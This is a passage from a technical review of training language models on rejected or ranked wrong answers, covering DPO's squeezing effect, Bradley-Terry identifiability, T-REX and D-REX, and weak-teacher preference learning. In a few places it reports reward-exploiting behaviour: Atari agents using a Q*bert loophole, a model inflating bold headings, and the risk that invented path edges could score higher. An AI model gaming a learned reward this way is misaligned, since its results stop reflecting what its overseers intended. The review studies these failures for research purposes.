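A mixed method, which keeps the acceptances but gives them a tenth of the weight, did not decline in this way. It scored 76.6% on MATH at the first attempt and 96.7% within 256 attempts. On AIME, it had the highest pass@256, at 56.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long training may need some acceptances, or that training on rejections could be a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

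### When a rejection strengthens another mistake

A rejection can also lower the probability of the correct answer. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls the cause the squeezing effect and analyses methods that, like DPO, lower the log-probability of a rejected answer. In these methods, a step changes the rejected answer's score by −(1 − π_y) and the score of every other answer v by +π_v. This is the step from the previous formula without the factor π_y, so it stays large even if the student hardly ever gives the rejected answer.

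It follows that, for a small step, an answer *i* gains probability only if

$$\pi_i>\sum_j\pi_j^2-\pi_y.$$

The sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability in the distribution. So if the supervisor rejects the student's most likely answer, the right-hand side is zero or negative and every other answer gains. If the supervisor rejects a very unlikely answer, the right-hand side stays close to the sum of squares. When one answer dominates the distribution, it may then be the only one likely enough to gain.

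Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.8, the correct one 0.19 and a second wrong one 0.01, and the supervisor rejects the last:

| | Dominant wrong answer | Correct answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| After simple scaling | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 |
| After one step of size 1 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

The rejection is accurate, but the correct answer loses two fifths of its probability, and nearly all of that loss goes to the dominant mistake. Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simple softmax model, rejecting an answer always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely remaining answer. They also find that the effect is worse when the distribution is more peaked or the rejected answer is less likely. Both conditions are common in language models, which choose from tens of thousands of tokens and give most of them almost no probability.

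Ren and Sutherland trained small language models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on preference pairs about general assistant behaviour. Other models or people had written the responses, so the student gave many of them a low probability. During DPO, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely, along with almost every other response they tracked. The student's own top choice at each position in the text gained probability instead, and the summed log-probability of these choices rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after preference tuning.

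*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same problem in image-and-text models and traces it to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers to which the student already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected answer's contribution to the gradient can remain disproportionately large.

### What prevents collapse

The most direct safeguard is to reject only answers that the student writes. In the example above, the student gives the dominant wrong answer 80 times as often as the rare one, so about 99% of the rejections would fall on the dominant answer. With a full verifier, these rejections on average raise the total probability of correct answers, as the equivalence with acceptances implies. A single rejection can still do harm. The version of the loss that Zhu and colleagues used in training divides by the probability that each token had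 when the student wrote it. This cancels the factor π_y, so a rare answer causes a full-sized step whenever it appears.

Clipping limits how far such a step can go. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a rejected token has no further effect once its probability has fallen 20% below its value when the student wrote the answer. The student then has to write new answers before training can lower that token's probability further.

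It also helps if the loss is bounded below. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that many methods for making answers less likely reverse the direction of ordinary training, which forfeits the usual guarantees that training will converge. A method that lowers the logarithm of a rejected answer's probability can keep pushing forever, because the logarithm has no lower limit. Lowering the probability itself avoids this, since a probability can't fall below zero and its gradient shrinks as it approaches zero. The loss −ln(1 − *p*) that Chou and colleagues recommend for complementary labels has the same advantage. For a single rejected token, it moves the scores in the same direction as negative sample reinforcement.

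If the rejected answers come from elsewhere, the student can first learn to produce them. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before running DPO, so that DPO would reject answers the model was already likely to give. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone, and ChatGPT preferred its answers in 47% of comparisons. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude 3 preferred them in 60%.

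Developers can also add a reward for high entropy. Zhu and colleagues calculate that such a reward makes likely tokens less probable and unlikely ones more probable, regardless of whether they make sense. By contrast, rejections keep most of the student's ranking and lower the probability only of what the supervisor has marked as wrong. Zhu and colleagues did include an entropy reward in their own training, with a very small weight.

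None of these safeguards fully explains or prevents the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw after hundreds of steps. One plausible cause is that once the student has mastered the easier problems, most of its rejections come from problems it can't solve. It gives correct answers to those problems very little probability, so each step mainly shifts probability from one wrong answer to another.

### Plausible mistakes

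If rejecting unlikely answers is useless or harmful, plausible mistakes should make better training material. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. The method trains one copy of a model to imitate correct answers and another to imitate wrong ones, then scores each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second. Neither copy is trained to lower the probability of wrong answers.

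On ARC, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60% before training and 66% after training on correct answers. Adding the second copy raised this to 81%. Using the untrained model in place of the first copy gave similar results, so the correct answers were almost unnecessary. Most of the gain came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points.

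Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. Near misses, taken from the other options for the same question, worked best. Answers to different science questions helped less, but even unrelated phrases from HellaSwag, a test about completing everyday descriptions, brought accuracy to 70%. A copy trained on such phrases probably learns to ignore the question, so subtracting its score removes the advantage an option gets just from common wording.

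Near misses may also help because the same kind of author wrote the wrong options in the training and test questions. The second copy can therefore learn what invented wrong options tend to look like, which has little to do with science. This concern is greater for HellaSwag, where a language model wrote the wrong endings. Accuracy there rose from 83% to 96%, but the second copy may partly have learned to recognise machine-written text. The method also can't easily generate answers, so it has no direct use on open-ended problems.

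Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They rewarded it most for properly formatted solutions that reached a wrong answer through reasoning that another model rated highly. They then used these as the rejected solutions in preference pairs and the student's own correct solutions as the chosen ones, so the student did not learn from rejections alone.

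The gains were small. All the students had already gone through reinforcement learning. Over seven tests, the convincing mistakes raised the average by 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's published averages are too low because it divides the sum of seven scores by eight. The abstract reports an improvement of 2.03 points over models trained by reinforcement learning, but this figure matches the gap to students that had also imitated wrong solutions. For the 7B model, the whole gain came from ARC, and the average of the other six tests fell slightly.

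When Di and colleagues used wrong solutions from plain sampling as the rejected answers, all three student models got worse. Convincing mistakes therefore seem to be safer training material than ordinary ones, even if they add little to what reinforcement learning has already achieved.

### Imitating wrong reasoning

Some researchers instead train the student to imitate wrong solutions. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems and sorted its solutions by whether the final answer matched the stored one. They then trained five student models on either the right solutions or the wrong ones.

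The models trained on wrong solutions did surprisingly well. Training Qwen2.5-7B on either wrong or right solutions raised its average accuracy in mathematics from 41% to about 53.5%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 73% after training on wrong solutions and 61% after training on right ones. Tian and colleagues argue that wrong solutions contain many valid steps and more varied reasoning, which keeps the model from memorising a few patterns.

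However, most of the "wrong" solutions in mathematics were probably right. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, and it attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 (71%) to grading mistakes, where the stored answer was wrong or the program had misread a correct one. They repeated the experiment with training questions from MMLU, where grading mistakes accounted for 23% of the errors. Outside the training subject, the advantage of training on wrong solutions was then about 2 points in mathematics and 1.4 on other tests, compared with 12 and 4 in the first experiment.

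Di and colleagues also tried having their three students imitate wrong solutions after reinforcement learning, and this lowered the average score of all three. At best, these results support keeping solutions that an unreliable grader has marked wrong. They give little evidence that a student learns to reason well from reasoning that is actually wrong.

### What the students surpassed

All of these studies used stored solutions to judge whether answers were right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues' checker compares the student's final answer with a reference, and Hamdan and Yuret took their wrong options from tests with an answer key. The student cannot surpass a supervisor that has the answers, either in sense (a), answering alone, or in sense (b), the accuracy of the verdicts.

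Sense (c) compares the student's answers with the best answer in its training data. In this sense, training on rejections alone gives a clear positive result. Zhu and colleagues updated their student only on wrong answers, yet its share of correct answers on the training problems rose. But the student could already write many of those correct answers, so training only had to preserve them.

Sense (d) requires the student to solve problems that it could not solve before, even with many attempts. After training on rejections alone, pass@256 on MATH and AMC23 was the same as the base model's. On AIME 2025 it rose from 46.7% to 53.3%, or only two more problems out of 30. This gain could easily be luck, because a model that rarely solves a problem may or may not solve it in 256 attempts.

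The student never sees the stored answers, only a verdict on each answer it gives. A set of unit tests or a proof checker that gave the same verdicts would produce the same training, even if it could not solve a single problem. So the results apply to any supervisor that can reject as accurately as a program with the answers. They don't show that a supervisor without the answers can be that accurate. Undetected errors would change the outcome, because probability taken from rejected answers could move to wrong answers the supervisor missed.

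Wrongly rejecting correct answers can also make the model worse. Di and colleagues tested a version in which the "wrong" solutions could be correct. After preference tuning on the resulting pairs, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.0% on five mathematics tests, compared with 34.5% after tuning on the normal version and 33.3% before any tuning.

### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a student new abilities or only brings out those it already has. Yue and colleagues take the second view of reinforcement learning in general, because the trained models they tested lost their advantage over the base model when both could make many attempts. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training on rejections. The gradient in their method raises each alternative in proportion to its current probability, so they describe the method as refining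 existing knowledge instead of introducing new behaviour.

The experiments mostly support this view. After training, Qwen3-4B was almost exactly as accurate in its non-reasoning mode as it already was in its reasoning mode, which suggests that training mainly taught it to use an existing skill in the other mode. Hamdan and Yuret's result is hard to explain in any other way. Each of the 64 additional wrong answers ruled out one of four options on a training question. Together they supplied only about 27 bits of information, all about the training questions, so they can't have contained the scientific facts needed for about 175 more correct answers on the test.

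However, a flat pass@256 curve can hide large improvements on the hardest problems. If training raised a student's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in ten thousand per attempt, the curve would hardly move.

Making existing skills more reliable can also amount to a new ability. If a proof needs 20 steps and the student gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If rejections on easier problems raise its reliability to 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time, even though the training taught it no new kind of step. By sense (d), this student has surpassed its former self, but someone who looks only at the individual steps would say that it had the ability all along.

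Training on rejections also has a theoretical advantage on very hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with the average for the same problem, so the student learns nothing when all eight answers are wrong. Training on rejections still steers the student away from all eight. But it steers the student towards other answers that it was already likely to give, and most of those are also wrong because the number of possible solutions is enormous.

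The 2026 studies of training on wrong solutions don't settle the dispute. Tian and colleagues found that students trained on wrong solutions solved more problems outside mathematics than students trained on right ones when given 4 to 32 attempts. But those students imitated another model, so any new ability may have come from that model. The students may also have had the ability before training, and 32 attempts are too few to rule that out. Di and colleagues measured accuracy on single attempts, which can rise either because a model gains a new ability or because it uses an old one more reliably. A better test would train a student only on rejections and then count newly solved problems the way *Flat-RLVR* does.

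Current evidence suggests that rejections bring out what a student already knows, at least in the short training runs that researchers have tried. New abilities of the 20-step kind would probably require much longer training on a wide range of problems, and training on rejections alone has so far failed under those conditions.

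## What an ordering of wrong answers determines

Rejecting an answer lowers its probability but mostly leaves the student's other answers in their old order. Ranking two wrong answers can help more, because the difference between them may point towards a right answer that neither contains. How much it helps depends on what the right answer has in common with the ranked answers.

### Scores behind the comparisons

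Most methods that learn from rankings assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives every answer *i* a score *u*ᵢ and assumes that the supervisor prefers *i* to *j* with probability

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}=\sigma(u_i-u_j),$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer with a lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a lead of 3 wins 95%.

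Only differences between scores appear in the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes neither the formula's result nor which answer is best. If the supervisor's comparisons link all the answers, directly or through other answers, unlimited comparisons fix every score up to that constant. If the answers fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own constant, as *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) points out. This ambiguity is more serious, because the comparisons can't determine whether an answer in one group should score higher than an answer in another.

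An answer that the supervisor never compared with another forms its own group, so any score for it fits the data. This is true of the correct answer when the supervisor ranks only wrong ones. In the shortest-path example of Yao and colleagues, the correct path has length 5. A million comparisons between the path of length 8 and the path of length 11 fit equally well whether the correct path scores −100 or +100. If the supervisor excludes wrong classes instead, the right class can be identified as the one that is never excluded. Absence from a ranking doesn't identify the correct answer, because most of the answers that were never compared are also wrong.

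A supervisor who ranks wrong answers without error can reveal less about them than one who sometimes errs. Ford proved in 1957, in a theorem cited by Fang and colleagues, that the best-fitting scores are finite only if, however the answers are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Someone who adds up lengths correctly always prefers 8 to 11, so the fit keeps improving as the gap between the two scores grows, without limit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that error-free comparisons determine only the order of the answers, while comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise also determine how far apart they are. For example, if a supervisor prefers 8 to 9 only 60% of the time but 8 to 11 90% of the time, we can infer that 8 is closer in score to 9 than to 11. This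 inference requires the errors to follow the assumed formula exactly, which people's errors are unlikely to do.

The Bradley-Terry model also can't represent a supervisor who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These preferences can arise when the supervisor judges each pair by the most obvious difference between the two answers. Ten answers have 45 pairwise probabilities, and the Bradley-Terry model has to reproduce all of them with nine free numbers.

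### How DPO turns scores into probabilities

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built DPO on this model. They start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward *r* without moving far from the reference model π₀:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big).$$

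The KL divergence measures how far the student π has moved, and β sets the price of moving. The best student for a given reward has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The number *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from another. What remains is an implicit reward, *r̂*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)), which depends only on how much more or less likely the answer has become. In terms of this reward, the DPO loss given earlier for a chosen answer *a*₊ and a rejected answer *a*₋ is simply

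$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(a_+)-\hat r(a_-)\big).$$

It is small when the student's implicit rewards predict the supervisor's choice with confidence. Its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(a_-)-\hat r(a_+)\big)\Big[\nabla\log\pi(a_+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(a_-\mid x)\Big].$$

Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor that scales the step is close to β when the student ranks the pair in the wrong order and shrinks towards zero as the student learns the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

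DPO inherits the gap in what comparisons determine. Suppose a student gives the path of length 5 a probability of 0.1, the path of length 8 a probability of 0.4 and the path of length 11 a probability of 0.5. A somewhat careless supervisor prefers 8 to 11 in four comparisons out of five. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when the odds of 8 against 11 are four times what they were, so they should rise from 0.8 to 3.2. All three of these students achieve that:

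| | Length 5 (correct) | Length 8 | Length 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| Never finds the correct path | 0 | 0.762 | 0.238 |
| Finds it as often as before | 0.100 | 0.686 | 0.214 |
| Nearly always finds it | 0.900 | 0.076 | 0.024 |

The loss is the same for the last three rows. If the student stores a separate score for each path, training raises the score of 8 and lowers that of 11 by the same amount, leaving the score of 5 unchanged. The probability of the correct path then falls slightly, to 0.087. If 8 had started at 0.2 and 11 at 0.7, the correct path's probability would have risen to 0.118. In both cases, it changes only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

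### A direction without a stopping point

A student can learn about an answer it never saw ranked only if that answer shares features with the ranked ones. The student then needs one function that computes scores from answers' features, rather than a separate score for each answer. Fang and colleagues note that such a shared function lets a reward model predict preferences about answers that nobody has compared. A neural network learns such a function, but the features it learns depend on the network and its earlier training as well as on the comparisons.

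For paths, suppose the score depends on two features:

$$\text{score}=-w\times(\text{length})-v\times(\text{number of invented edges}).$$

An invented edge is a link that the student writes down but the network doesn't have. Ranking the path of length 8 above the path of length 11 shows that *w* is positive, so shorter paths are better. This is enough to rank the correct path of length 5 above both, so a student that searches for higher scores can find an answer better than any in its training data.

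But the student may also write a "path" of length 2 that includes one invented edge. Its score is −2*w* − *v*, while the correct path scores −5*w*, so the invented path scores higher if *v* is less than 3*w*. The ranking gives no information about *v* because neither of the ranked paths had an invented edge, and more comparisons between genuine paths would not give any either.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If someone compares every possible stretch of behaviour in an environment, any number of times and with Bradley-Terry noise, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step but don't constrain the reward of impossible steps at all. This hardly matters for a robot or a video game player, which can't take an impossible step, but it matters more for a language model, which can write one down.

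One well-chosen comparison between two wrong answers would settle the question. If the supervisor ranks a genuine path of length 11 above a path of length 7 with an invented edge, then −11*w* > −7*w* − *v*, so *v* > 4*w*, and the invented path of length 2 ranks below the correct one. But to rank the pair this way, the supervisor has to check the edges against a map, because a supervisor who only adds up the lengths the student states would rank the path of length 7 higher.

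The ranking also doesn't determine where to stop. You can't tell from "8 beats 11" that 5 is possible and 4 is not. That information has to come from the map, from a procedure that checks proposed paths, or from what the student already knows about the network. Rankings based on simpler features also leave the stopping point open. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), a language model trained to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two went from writing about 6 headings per answer to writing 81.

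Some orderings of wrong answers are enough to identify the right one. Suppose the hidden answer is the whole number 5, and "less wrong" means closer to it. Ranking 4 above 7 shows that the answer is below 5.5, and ranking 6 above 3 shows that it is above 4.5. Together the rankings leave only 5, although neither pair contained it. However, to give both rankings, the supervisor must already know a good part of the answer, as with ranking bronchitis above acid reflux.

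### Learning from ranked poor play

Researchers studied extrapolation from ranked failures in games and robotics before they tried it on language models. This work built on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward someone is pursuing from how they perform a task. The inferred reward is usually one that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, so a student trained on poor demonstrations also performs poorly. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), which looks instead for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

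For Atari video games, they took 12 recorded games from an artificial player at various early stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. They then trained a network to give each moment of play a reward, after hiding the score and the number of lives on the screen. The loss was Bradley-Terry, with the sum of the rewards over a stretch of play as its score. Finally, a new player practised for 50 million frames to maximise the learned reward. The table gives its true score, averaged over 30 games for the best of three training runs:

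| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Did the learned reward track the true score beyond the demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Yes |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Yes |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Poorly |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Poorly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Poorly |

The student beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, which is surpassing in sense (c). In the first five games, the features that distinguished slightly better play from bad play evidently also distinguished good play. In Pong, the network learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner. The huge score in Q\*bert came from a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that no demonstration contained. Luck probably contributed to this success, because the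 learned reward matched the true score poorly in that game.

Exact scores give a supervisor a lot of information, so Brown and colleagues also tested weaker rankings, made by crowdworkers who compared pairs of recorded games. They took the most common of six verdicts on each pair and dropped the pairs that ended in a tie or in "not sure". The remaining verdicts were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and the student still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to move forward, the method tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. The crowdworkers didn't need to know how to play well, because the student gained its skill from 50 million frames of practice in a game where it couldn't make impossible moves.

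*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) then removed the human ranker. Its method, D-REX, trains a player to copy unranked demonstrations, then has it play games with varying fractions of its actions chosen at random. D-REX ranks these games from least to most random and passes the ranked games to T-REX. The supervisor is now a program that has no information about the task except how much noise it added.

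The student beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Breakout it scored 95, compared with 59 for the best demonstration, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, it scored 973, compared with 188. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. It scored 22,544 in Q\*bert by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

D-REX needs the copied player to be clearly better than random and to get steadily worse as noise increases. Both conditions held fairly well in these tasks, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that more noise may not always worsen performance in more complex domains. It also notes that T-REX and D-REX both fix the reward before the student starts to practise, so the student can run into situations that the reward network was not trained on. For written solutions, the ranking might be correct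 but useless, because random words make a proof worse, yet a student that learns to avoid garbled text has learned little about valid reasoning.

Brown and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. Let *J*\* be the total reward that the best possible player expects and *J*_D the demonstrations' average, with each later step counting γ times as much as the one before. If the estimated reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, the student does better than *J*_D whenever

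$$J^*-J_D>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here ε_Φ measures how far the student's behaviour is from the best player's, and ‖ε‖∞ is the learned reward's largest error in any situation. The demonstrator must therefore leave enough room for improvement, and the learned reward must be accurate. Suppose γ = 0.99 and each step earns between 0 and 1, so the highest possible total is 100. If the demonstrator falls short of the best player by 50, and the student behaves exactly like the best player, the learned reward may be off by at most 0.25 per step. This limit applies in every situation, including those that no demonstration reached, and a ranking of poor games can't establish that the learned reward meets it.

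If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, each random comparison halves the set of weights that fit, so seven comparisons eliminate about 99% of them. But Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can collect random comparisons in practice. In the path example, comparing only genuine paths reduces the uncertainty about *w* but never about *v*.

### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

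Geng and colleagues prove that rankings can improve a student that is already better than the sources of both answers. Their setting is a simple classifier with two classes. An input *x* is a list of *d* random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and its true class depends on which side of a plane it lies. An arrow θ\*, at right angles to the plane, defines the correct classifier. Every other classifier has an arrow of its own, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that arrow and θ\*. If α is the cosine of the angle, called the alignment here, then

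$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\arccos\alpha}{\pi}.$$

An alignment of 1 gives perfect accuracy and an alignment of 0 gives 50%, the same as guessing.

Two teachers label every input, and the student is trained to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse one's. The loss is the log-probability of the rejected label minus that of the chosen one, so when the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing from that input. Averaged over all inputs, the update moves the student's parameter vector in the direction θ_c − θ_r, where θ_c and θ_r are the parameter vectors of the better and worse teachers, both of length 1. Because θ_c is better aligned with θ\*, this difference has a component towards θ\*, however weak the two teachers are.

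The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. Write *e*₀, *e*_c and *e*_r for the parts of the student's and the teachers' arrows that are at right angles to θ\*, again with each arrow scaled to length 1. Training can improve the student if

$$\kappa=\underbrace{(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)}_{\text{useful part}}-\underbrace{\alpha_0\;e_0\cdot(e_c-e_r)}_{\text{spurious part}}>0.$$

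The useful part grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The spurious part is positive when the step reinforces errors the student already makes.

For example, teachers with alignments of 0.3 and 0.1 are right about 60% and 53% of the time, and a student with an alignment of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time. The useful part is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.072, so the condition holds as long as *e*₀ · (*e*_c − *e*_r) is below 0.072/0.8 = 0.09. If the teachers are unrelated, the cosine between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors must therefore stay below about 0.11.

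High dimension helps because random arrows in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other. The cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√*d*, or 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.03 with 1,000. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the spurious part shrinks as *d* grows while the useful part stays the same. For this example, Geng and colleagues' bound guarantees that the condition holds for 90% of teacher pairs once *d* exceeds about 3,460, but a direct calculation suggests that about 140 dimensions are enough.

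But the gain is tiny. If all the errors are exactly at right angles, the best point along the student's path has an alignment of 0.8017, which raises accuracy from 79.5% to 79.6%. A student that starts at 60% would gain about 0.9 points from the same teachers. If the student moves about twice as far as the best point, its accuracy falls back to where it started, and with endless training it ends at about 55%, below the better teacher. Geng and colleagues' proof sets the number of training steps using κ, which depends on θ\*, so someone who doesn't know the right classifier can't calculate when to stop. In practice, they would need some correctly labeled examples to notice that accuracy had begun to fall.

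The theorem also isn't strictly about ranking wrong answers, because with two classes, one teacher is right whenever the two disagree. If their errors are unrelated, the teachers in the example disagree on about 49% of inputs, and the better teacher is right in about 57% of those cases. The supervisor only has to know which teacher is better overall, and the student learns from many comparisons that are only slightly more reliable than chance. The student was already more accurate than those comparisons and both teachers before training, so the notable result is that training on them improved it.

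### When the teachers share the student's mistakes

Higher dimension makes chance overlaps between errors small, but it doesn't remove overlaps that have a cause. Let the overlap be the cosine between the student's errors and a teacher's. For the same three classifiers:

| Better teacher's overlap with the student | Worse teacher's overlap with the student | κ | Effect of a short training run |
|---|---|---|---|
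| 0 | 0 | 0.072 | Improves the student |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.078 | Improves it |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.018 | Makes it worse |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.169 | Improves it more than twice as fast |

Errors that both teachers share with the student do no harm, because they cancel in the difference. The student gets worse when it shares clearly more errors with the better teacher than with the worse one. If the worse teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, an overlap of about 0.16 between the student's errors and the better teacher's is enough to turn the gain into a loss.

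Language models are likely to have overlapping errors, since they are trained on many of the same web pages and often on answers from the same larger models. The harmful pattern is also plausible, because a model needs some ability to learn a common misconception. Suppose the student and the better teacher both repeat a popular myth, while the worse teacher gives a different, confused answer. A supervisor who always prefers the more capable model's answer, as Geng and colleagues do in their language-model experiments, would then train the student to repeat the myth with more confidence, and more questions of the same kind would reinforce the error.

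The last row of the table suggests taking rejected answers from a model that makes the same mistakes as the student, and chosen answers from a model that makes different ones. Two models from one family, trained on the same text, may not make different mistakes. It would be safer to take the chosen answers from a model trained on different data, even if its lead over the model supplying the rejected answers were smaller, as long as it was still actually better.

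## Experiments that train on ranked failures

Yao and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether a language model can learn to give right answers from wrong ones alone. Geng and colleagues later tested a looser version, using pairs of answers from weak models. Many of those answers are right, so not every pair ranks two wrong answers, but the models that wrote them can be worse overall than the student trained on them.

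### Only wrong answers

Yao and colleagues chose four tasks on which some wrong answers are measurably closer to the truth than others. In Knowledge Crosswords, the model fills three blanks with names that fit a set of facts, and an answer with two correct blanks is less wrong than an answer with one. In the shortest-path task from the NLGraph benchmark, a shorter path is less wrong. In Bio Generation, the model writes a person's biography, and a program measures the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports. COM² is a multiple-choice test of common sense in which another model scores how plausible each option is.

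Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each generated ten answers to every question. Yao and colleagues used the answer key to remove the correct ones, then had language models rank the rest without the key. The best judge, GPT-4o, graded each answer from 0 to 5, and Yao and colleagues kept only the tenth of pairs whose grades differed most. These rankings agreed with the measures of wrongness 70.9% of the time, compared with 64.1% when half of the pairs were kept. When GPT-4o compared two answers directly, it gave the same result in both orders for only 60% of pairs.

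Most other methods did little better than chance, and the average over all of them was 55.3%. Fine distinctions were especially hard. In Knowledge Crosswords, judges were right only 46% of the time when comparing an answer with one correct blank to an answer with none. GPT-4o was also about a fifth less accurate when judging its own wrong answers than when judging those of the other two models.

Yao and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 ranked pairs at a time. The table shows its accuracy after training on GPT-4o's most confident rankings, next to its accuracy after training on pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The answers came either from Llama alone or from all three models:

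| Task | Before | Wrong pairs, Llama's answers | Wrong pairs, all three models | Right over wrong, Llama's answers | Right over wrong, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5% | 58.4% | 56.5% | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| Bio Generation | 2.7% | 7.5% | 12.9% | not tested | not tested |
| COM² | 66.9% | 68.1% | 67.7% | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 29.2% | 30.3% | 15.3% | 26.8% |

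A biography counts as correct here if Wikipedia supports more than 90% of its statements. Accuracy rose considerably on the two open-ended tasks but hardly at all on the two multiple-choice tasks. When the pairs used answers from all three models, training on right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy by an average of 13 points on the three tasks that allow the comparison, and training on pairs of wrong answers raised it by 6.

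The shortest-path task is the exception, because pairs of wrong answers worked better there than right-over-wrong pairs. The advantage seems to come from GPT-4o's grades, or from keeping only pairs whose grades were far apart, rather than from wrong answers being better to train on. When Yao and colleagues ranked Llama's wrong paths by the true measure instead of by GPT-4o's grades, accuracy reached only 18.2%, close to the 15.3% from right-over-wrong pairs.

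### Better rankings did not give better students

More accurate rankings did not help the student more, although they should have if it was learning from the order of the answers. Averaged over the four tasks, rankings by the true measure raised the student's accuracy by 4 to 5 points, while GPT-4o's most confident rankings raised it by 6 to 7. Across all their ranking methods, Yao and colleagues found no significant relation between the accuracy of the rankings and the gain in right answers, although there was a clear one for biographies.

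One possible reason is that the true measure was applied to every kind of pair, including close calls, while GPT-4o's rankings covered only pairs with a large gap. GPT-4o may also have rewarded qualities that the measure doesn't capture, such as careful working. Much of the gain may instead have come from preference tuning itself, for example because the student learned to finish its answers in the expected format. Training on reversed rankings would help separate these explanations.

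Chance could also explain part of the results. Yao and colleagues had 625 questions for each of three tasks and 380 for shortest paths, and tested on only a tenth of them. With 62 test questions, a score of 58% has a standard error of up to six points, which is larger than any gain in the table from wrong pairs on Knowledge Crosswords or COM². The 16-point gain on shortest paths is more convincing because accuracy rose in all eight versions of the training, but it was measured on only 38 questions.

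The method brought no clear gain on medical exam questions or college science problems, where there is no simple measure of how wrong an answer is. Four alternatives to DPO did badly on shortest-path problems. SimPO collapsed in all six runs and IPO in four. Yao and colleagues attribute these poor results to noise in the rankings and note that they had not tuned the settings for these methods.
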